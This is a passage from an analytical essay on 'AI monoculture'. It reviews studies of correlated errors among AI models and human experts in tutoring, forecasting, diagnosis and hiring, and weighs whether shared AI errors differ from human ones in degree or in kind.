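The same research examined nine commercial systems for tasks such as speech recognition, but did not compare them with humans. These systems also succeeded or failed together more often than expected. Improvements to one system mainly helped people whom the other systems already classified correctly.

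### When people set the standard

Many professional judgments can be checked only against other people's opinions. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, studied recordings of mathematics tutoring. Two trained raters separately classified 100 moments in which a tutor had to work out why a pupil gave a wrong answer, for example because of a slip in calculation or a gap in understanding. The raters then resolved their 29 disagreements by discussion. Three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic classified the same moments.

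In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared AI judges with human ratings of essays, chatbot replies and other texts. The table compares the two studies using kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. For the texts, this is a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The last column gives the agreement between the two raters for tutoring, and between one rater and the average of the others for the texts.

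| Material | Models with one another | Models with the human standard | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' errors in tutoring | 0.76 to 0.78 | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot replies | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in conversations about a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
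| Replies in conversations with a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Except on essays, the models matched the human standard about as well as a person did, but agreed with one another more than people did. Someone who saw only how much the models agreed would overestimate their accuracy.

This pattern does not prove that the models share errors, because accurate models would also agree with one another more than with noisy human ratings. The human raters in Rao and Callison-Burch's data also had different instructions from the models, so the models might have consistently applied a different standard. But the models did tend to depart from the ratings in the same way. One system, a classifier called Jev, reports a confidence level with each verdict. On Jev's most confident errors, the other models gave the same verdict 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if their errors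 were independent.

The tutoring study gives a clearer example of a shared bias. All three models diagnosed a gap in understanding too often. In one recording, a pupil began a correct division and the sound cut out before the answer. The human raters decided that nobody could diagnose the mistake, but all three models attributed it to a gap in understanding. A majority vote among the models agreed with the human standard no better than the best single model did.

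Some of the gap in agreement comes from the study's design. Cohn and colleagues ran each model three times and used its most common answer, which removes some of its noise, while each person answered once. All three models also received the same 17 worked examples. The two raters set the standard themselves, so the study can reveal bias the models share but not bias the raters share.

### Why forecasting errors look so alike

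Spiro tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The range for people is 0.1 to 0.3, but that range is unconfirmed, and the comparison also has a more basic problem.

Suppose two forecasters know that each of 100 unrelated events has a 30 per cent chance of happening, so both forecast 30 per cent every time. Both forecasts are 70 points too low when an event happens and 30 points too high when it doesn't. Their errors have a correlation of 1, even though neither forecaster could have done better.

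Now suppose that each forecaster separately tosses a coin before every question and says 10 or 50 per cent. Their misjudgments are unrelated, but their errors still correlate at 0.84, because the same unpredictable outcome enters both. The error correlation is:

error correlation = (U + C) / (U + V)

U is the variance from the unpredictability of the events, V is the variance of each forecaster's misjudgments, and C is the covariance between the two forecasters' misjudgments. In the example, U is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, V is 0.2² = 0.04, and C is 0.

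Spiro's figures allow a rough correction. The models' mean squared errors were between 0.16 and 0.18, and removing their average bias towards "yes" leaves a variance of about 0.16. The Metaculus crowd's mean squared error was 0.084. If the crowd's forecasts were as good as possible, U is also 0.084, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' errors. The correlation between their misjudgments would then also be about 0.5, not 0.77. If better forecasts were possible, U would be smaller and the correlation between the models' misjudgments higher.

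The same arithmetic applies to people. With U at 0.084, two unbiased forecasters with unrelated misjudgments could have an error correlation as low as 0.3 only if each had a mean squared error of about 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50 per cent to every question. The errors of competent human forecasters would therefore almost certainly correlate well above 0.3 on these questions. The lower human range must come from other tasks, and a fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions.

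Kim and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when 20 models rated how well résumés matched jobs. They calculated each model's error by subtracting a person's rating from the model's, and found correlations of about 0.65 between the errors of typical models from different companies. If the person misjudged a résumé, that mistake entered both models' errors and made them look more alike.

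### When professionals take the same advice

If many professionals consult similar AI models, their own errors could also become more alike. Suppose two doctors each misdiagnose 30 per cent of patients, independently of each other, so both misdiagnose the same 9 per cent. They then start using an AI system that misdiagnoses 20 per cent of patients, and each independently follows it 80 per cent of the time. Each doctor's error rate falls to 22 per cent, but the share of patients both misdiagnose rises to about 15 per cent.

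A patient who sees one doctor is better off, but a patient who seeks a second opinion is more likely to hear two wrong answers. If the AI system were wrong about only 10 per cent of patients, each doctor's error rate would fall to 14 per cent, and the chance that both doctors were wrong would fall to 7.7 per cent. The doctors' errors would still become correlated, at about 0.48, but patients would be better off whether they saw one doctor or two.

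Spiro tested whether AI models had influenced human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Between the end of October 2022 and the start of February 2023, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts. But both tended towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no significant influence. For every 10 points by which a model's forecast differed from the crowd's, the crowd moved an estimated extra 0.2 points towards the model's forecast, with a plausible range from −0.3 to 0.7.

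This result is only weak evidence that AI has no influence. A study of this size would detect a true effect equal to the estimate only about 23 per cent of the time, and Spiro calculates that a reasonable chance of finding it would require about 500 questions. The crowd's forecast is also a median, which a minority of AI users would barely move. The models' forecasts date from 2025, so they may differ from the advice that the original ChatGPT gave in early 2023.

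In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 42 orthopaedic doctors in China to diagnose 40 written cases, each of a different rare disease. The doctors then saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had diagnosed 36 of the cases correctly, and diagnosed all the cases again. No doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis, and average accuracy rose from 42 to 69 per cent among the 27 mid-career doctors and from 59 to 83 per cent among the 15 senior ones.

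The doctors' errors overlapped before they saw any advice. In 14 of the 40 cases, at least two-thirds of the mid-career doctors were right. If every case had been equally hard and their errors independent, that would have happened in fewer than one case on average.

In 13 cases, most mid-career doctors were still wrong after seeing the model's advice. The model's first suggestion was wrong in only four cases, so in at least nine of the 13 the doctors had seen the right answer. Most of their remaining shared errors therefore came from their own judgment, not from copying the model's mistakes.

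The experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is bad, because only four cases could test that, and the researchers had warned the doctors that the suggestions might be wrong. The results also record only whether each diagnosis was right, so they do not show whether the doctors who were still wrong made the same wrong diagnosis. The research on financial analysts who use AI has a similar gap.

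## Whether AI monoculture differs in degree or in kind

Doctors' errors overlap even when none of them consults an AI system. If they all came to rely on one system, that overlap might grow, or they might face risks that shared textbooks and guidelines don't create. AI monoculture differs in kind from shared human error if AI systems carry some risk that equally accurate doctors with equally correlated errors don't, and only in degree otherwise.

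### One scale for people and machines

The correlations measured for people and for AI systems overlap. Different AI models of similar accuracy had an error correlation of 0.42 in one of Chen's tests, and Barnett's results imply a correlation of up to 0.46 between two people's missed diagnoses. Clemen and Winkler's economic forecasters had correlations of 0.82 or more, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from a single model. The tasks differ, and some of the economists' correlation comes from events nobody could have foreseen. Even so, the figures don't show all human experts near 0 and all AI systems near 1.

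Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about two mathematical models of hiring, one by Kleinberg and Raghavan and the other by Peng and Garg. Both favour "polyculture", in which each firm uses its own evaluator. In Peng and Garg's model, many firms score every candidate with some random error, and a candidate gets an offer if any firm's score passes a cutoff. As the number of firms grows, the firms end up hiring only the best candidates, provided that very large errors are rare.

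Both models assume that the firms' errors are independent, which Hedden and Raghavan call implausible for both people and algorithms. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Algorithms learn from overlapping data and process the same résumés. The more the errors overlap, the smaller the advantage of polyculture, so a fair comparison sets AI monoculture against human evaluators who already share some errors.

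In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure of shared failure. It divides the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. The researchers note that it applies equally to human decisions, so it can be used to compare people with machines.

### When every door closes for the same reason

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, give the main argument for a difference in kind. They imagine a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They argue that this rule is foolish but does not wrong the applicants, because employers have no general duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. But if one system replaces thousands of managers, each with their own good, biased or foolish criteria, a single foolish criterion can shut the same person out of a whole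 field. They argue that the wrong lies in this systematic exclusion, which a system can cause while passing standard tests of fairness between groups.

Such criteria can come from accidents in the training data. Creel and Hellman describe a system that seemed able to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans. It had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which portable scanners stamped on their images, because patients with pneumonia were more likely to have been scanned in the ambulance. American fire investigators made a comparable mistake when they took crazed glass as a sign of arson.

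Bommasani and colleagues explain why human hiring decisions usually vary somewhat. Companies need different people, and managers with the same prejudice may still choose different individuals. The amount of bias also differs between firms. One study they cite attributed 46 per cent of the racial bias in interview decisions to 21 per cent of firms. If every company used the same system with the same criteria, all this variation would disappear.

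Hedden and Raghavan reply that even when firms share a ranking, a candidate rejected by one firm need not be rejected by all, because the runner-up at one firm can be the top remaining candidate at the next. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one whether firms share a ranking or use separate ones. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and nobody knows anything about the rankings in advance. If the firms share a ranking, a given candidate is left out in 2 of the 6 possible orders, or a third. If they use separate rankings, the candidate is left out in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, also a third.

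This reply depends on jobs being scarce. Diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed correctly, so shared errors can increase the number of patients who never get a correct diagnosis. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future research.

### How two firms lose by choosing the better ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan found that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces and no unusual event occurs. The following example uses their model with invented numbers.

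Two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, who are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate available. A firm can use its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Each firm's evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

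| The firm's choice | If the other firm uses its own evaluator | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| The algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both choose it and get 61.8. They would have got 62.1 if both had kept their own evaluators.

The firm that chooses second bears the loss. When both firms use the algorithm, the first hire is worth 73.6 on average, compared with 71.4 when both use evaluators. But the second firm must take the next name on the same list, worth 50.0 on average. With its own evaluator, it would get a fresh judgment of the remaining candidates and make a hire worth 52.7.

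The result depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In some cases, a firm even does better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

The losses can also be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4 per cent, and another with three firms where average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), by Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". According to Hedden and Raghavan, it shows that firms free to choose their own rankings achieve at least half of the best possible total value, and usually much more. This ratio means little if a bad hire can be a net loss to a firm, which Kleinberg and Raghavan's model allows.

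Kleinberg and Raghavan's model doesn't carry over directly to diagnosis, because a second doctor doesn't choose from what the first left behind. They extend their concern to any decision-makers whose evaluations are identical or highly correlated, whether or not they use an algorithm. Their model shows why shared evaluations can be harmful, but it gives little reason to think machines are a special case.

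### Putting diversity inside one system

Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture can keep the benefits of diversity if the shared system is an ensemble, which combines the judgments of many evaluators. They simulated 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1, and firms whose estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ensemble that averaged all the firms' estimates led to the best hires. Polyculture was a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm did clearly worse.

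The ensemble did better than polyculture because every decision used all the information, while each firm in the polyculture used only its own. But, like any average, an ensemble cannot remove errors its members share.

Building an ensemble can also be impractical. Combining hiring managers' opinions would require asking every manager about every candidate, which defeats much of the purpose of using an algorithm.

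An ensemble has another drawback when people want more than one opinion. Suppose three AI systems each misdiagnose 10 per cent of patients, with independent errors. A majority vote among them misdiagnoses 2.8 per cent, so a patient who visits one hospital is much better off if it uses the vote. But a patient who visits three hospitals gets only wrong answers 2.8 per cent of the time if all three use the vote, compared with 0.1 per cent if each uses a different system.

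### Six proposed differences

The table compares a widely used AI model with a clinical formula, such as the kidney equation, and with the members of a profession.

| Property | One AI model | Clinical formula | Members of a profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats an error exactly | Nearly, or exactly if its answers involve no randomness | Yes | No |
| Affects a very large number of decisions | Yes, in many fields | Yes, on one question | Yes |
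| Can spread within days | Yes | Possible | Rarely |
| One input can defeat every copy | Yes | Yes | Most members, but seldom all |
| Has no dissenters | Yes, unless users overrule it | Nearly | Rarely |
| One change corrects every copy | Yes | Yes | No |

No profession has all of these properties, but a formula already has most of them, and it repeats its errors more exactly than a chatbot does.

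AI models can affect a wider range of decisions than formulas can. The kidney equation affected only judgments about kidneys, but companies can adapt one large general-purpose model, called a foundation model, to hiring, lending and medicine. A person whom the model misjudges might then be harmed in all three. Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing a foundation model makes errors on different tasks fall on the same people, and the results were mixed. Errors overlapped more when developers left the model unchanged and trained only a simple layer on top than when they retrained the whole model. In tests on three data sets, sharing training data increased the overlap more reliably than sharing a foundation model did.

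The faster an error spreads, the more people it can affect before anyone notices. American fire investigators passed on the crazed-glass belief over decades, but a company that updates its model can change the answers its customers receive that same day.

Ordinary inputs can cause many models to err at once. Creel and Hellman describe unaltered photographs that image-recognition systems misclassify with high confidence, such as a squirrel on a wet stone that they label a sea lion. The systems all rely heavily on background texture because they learned from the same collection of images. Each of the burned rooms in Las Vegas similarly misled 50 of 53 investigators, who chose the wrong quarter of the room. But the other three were right, and copies of one model might not include such a minority.

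Dissenters also produce evidence, and Hedden and Raghavan consider its loss perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. Suppose doctors choose between two drugs and always give the one that has done better so far. If the better drug has a few unlucky results early on, they may abandon it and never discover their mistake. If five countries keep separate records, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of settling on the worse drug, all five will do so only about 0.03 per cent of the time. Anyone who later compares the countries can find the better drug, as a comparison of British and American textbooks could have exposed the crazed-glass error.

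Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, separate groups are less likely than a single group to leave society unable to identify the better option. They add that the problem may be mild in practice, because large online platforms deliberately try options that look worse and a few users who ignore the recommendations can supply the missing evidence.

### As the correlation approaches 1

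If two readers each miss 10 per cent of cancers and their misses are unrelated, the second catches 90 per cent of the cancers the first misses. That share falls to 45 per cent when their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 9 per cent at 0.9 and 0.9 per cent at 0.99, and reaches zero only at 1. The decline is steady, and no point on the scale separates human overlap from machine overlap, which supports the view that the difference in accuracy is one of degree.

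The difference between nearly perfect and perfect correlation matters more to a whole profession than to an individual patient. Suppose 1,000 hospitals follow the same recommendation, each with a 1 per cent chance of departing from it. A patient gains almost nothing by visiting a second hospital, but at least one hospital will almost certainly do something different, and its results may show that the recommendation is wrong.

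Correlation is also a poor guide when someone exploits an error deliberately. It measures how often judges fail together on the cases that happen to arise, but a fraudster chooses the case. Even if a system wrongly approves only one loan application in 10,000, someone who finds a false application that it approves could send similar ones to every bank that uses it. With access to a copy of the system, the fraudster could test thousands of versions in private. They could not do this with a human loan officer, who can also become suspicious and warn colleagues.

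People can exploit shared human methods too. A bank that knew how a rating agency calculated its grades could, in principle, design a security that barely earned AAA. Hedden and Raghavan point out that an ensemble of evaluators gives some protection. If a candidate games one of ten scores to gain 20 points, the average rises by only 2, while a real improvement of 5 points on every score raises the average by 5. But a trick that fools all ten evaluators would still succeed.

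Creel and Hellman note that tiny changes to an input can make some AI systems classify it completely differently. One explanation they cite is that the systems rely on patterns in their training data that predict well but make no sense to people. If so, systems trained on similar data might share these weaknesses. Deliberately exploiting these shared weaknesses would then be the best candidate for a difference in kind, but Creel and Hellman's examples of shared failures involve ordinary photographs, not deliberate attacks.

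### Whether AI errors are easier to repair

Monoculture may make errors easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination is easier to detect and remove when hiring depends on one algorithm. With many algorithms, the outcome also depends on how their rankings interact and which firm hires first.

An auditor can also submit thousands of patient records to a model twice, changing only the patient's race, and compare the answers. This test would not work on a doctor, who would soon notice the repetition. Correcting the model also does not require thousands of people to admit a mistake, whereas the new guide on fire patterns did in 1992.

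These advantages depend on having correct answers to check against, because a model that shares a profession's mistakes will pass a test that the profession wrote. The auditor also needs access to the system and has to persuade the company that sells it to accept the finding, which may be as hard as persuading a guideline committee. A correction helps future patients but does not undo past decisions, such as those that made Black patients lose waiting time for a kidney. An update can also introduce a new error for every user at once.

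Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that monoculture can make decisions slightly worse for a long time without causing a sudden failure that would prompt an investigation.

### Training models to fail on different cases

Another approach is to prevent shared errors during training. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether developers can train several models on one dataset so that each is accurate but they rarely all fail on the same case. The answer depends on why a model fails.

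Some errors come from chance in the training process, such as the random settings from which a model starts, and training again with new random settings may correct them. Suppose one training run is wrong about a particular patient 10 per cent of the time, and training on fresh data with the same random settings would change the answer no more than 1 per cent of the time. The theory then guarantees that, for at least 90 per cent of possible data sets, all five of five runs will be wrong about that patient at once no more than 0.24 per cent of the time.

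Other errors come from gaps in the data, and further runs on the same data cannot fix them. Suppose 1 applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual but well-qualified group, and the developers have 1,000 records chosen at random. There is a 37 per cent chance that the records include nobody from that group, in which case every model trained on them may reject its members. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes about 4,600 records, and 0.1 per cent takes about 6,900.

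Competition between companies does not fill gaps in training data if they all use the same data. Creel and Hellman support breaking up monopolies in hiring and lending algorithms but warn that this may not be enough. They cite a finding that medical AI systems learned disproportionately from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York, with few or none from the other 47 states.

Developers can also split their data between models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* compares one model trained on all the data with two models trained on separate halves. Each of the two may be less accurate, but in the worst case both fail on the same input less often than the single model fails. This result covers yes-or-no decisions where some rule available to the models is always right, and it has not yet been extended to messier problems.

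A patient who will get only one opinion therefore benefits most from an ensemble that uses all the data, while a patient who can get several opinions benefits most from dividing the data so that each system learns from different patients. Doctors trained at different hospitals already have some of this variety because they learn from different patients, though they often go on to follow the same guidelines.
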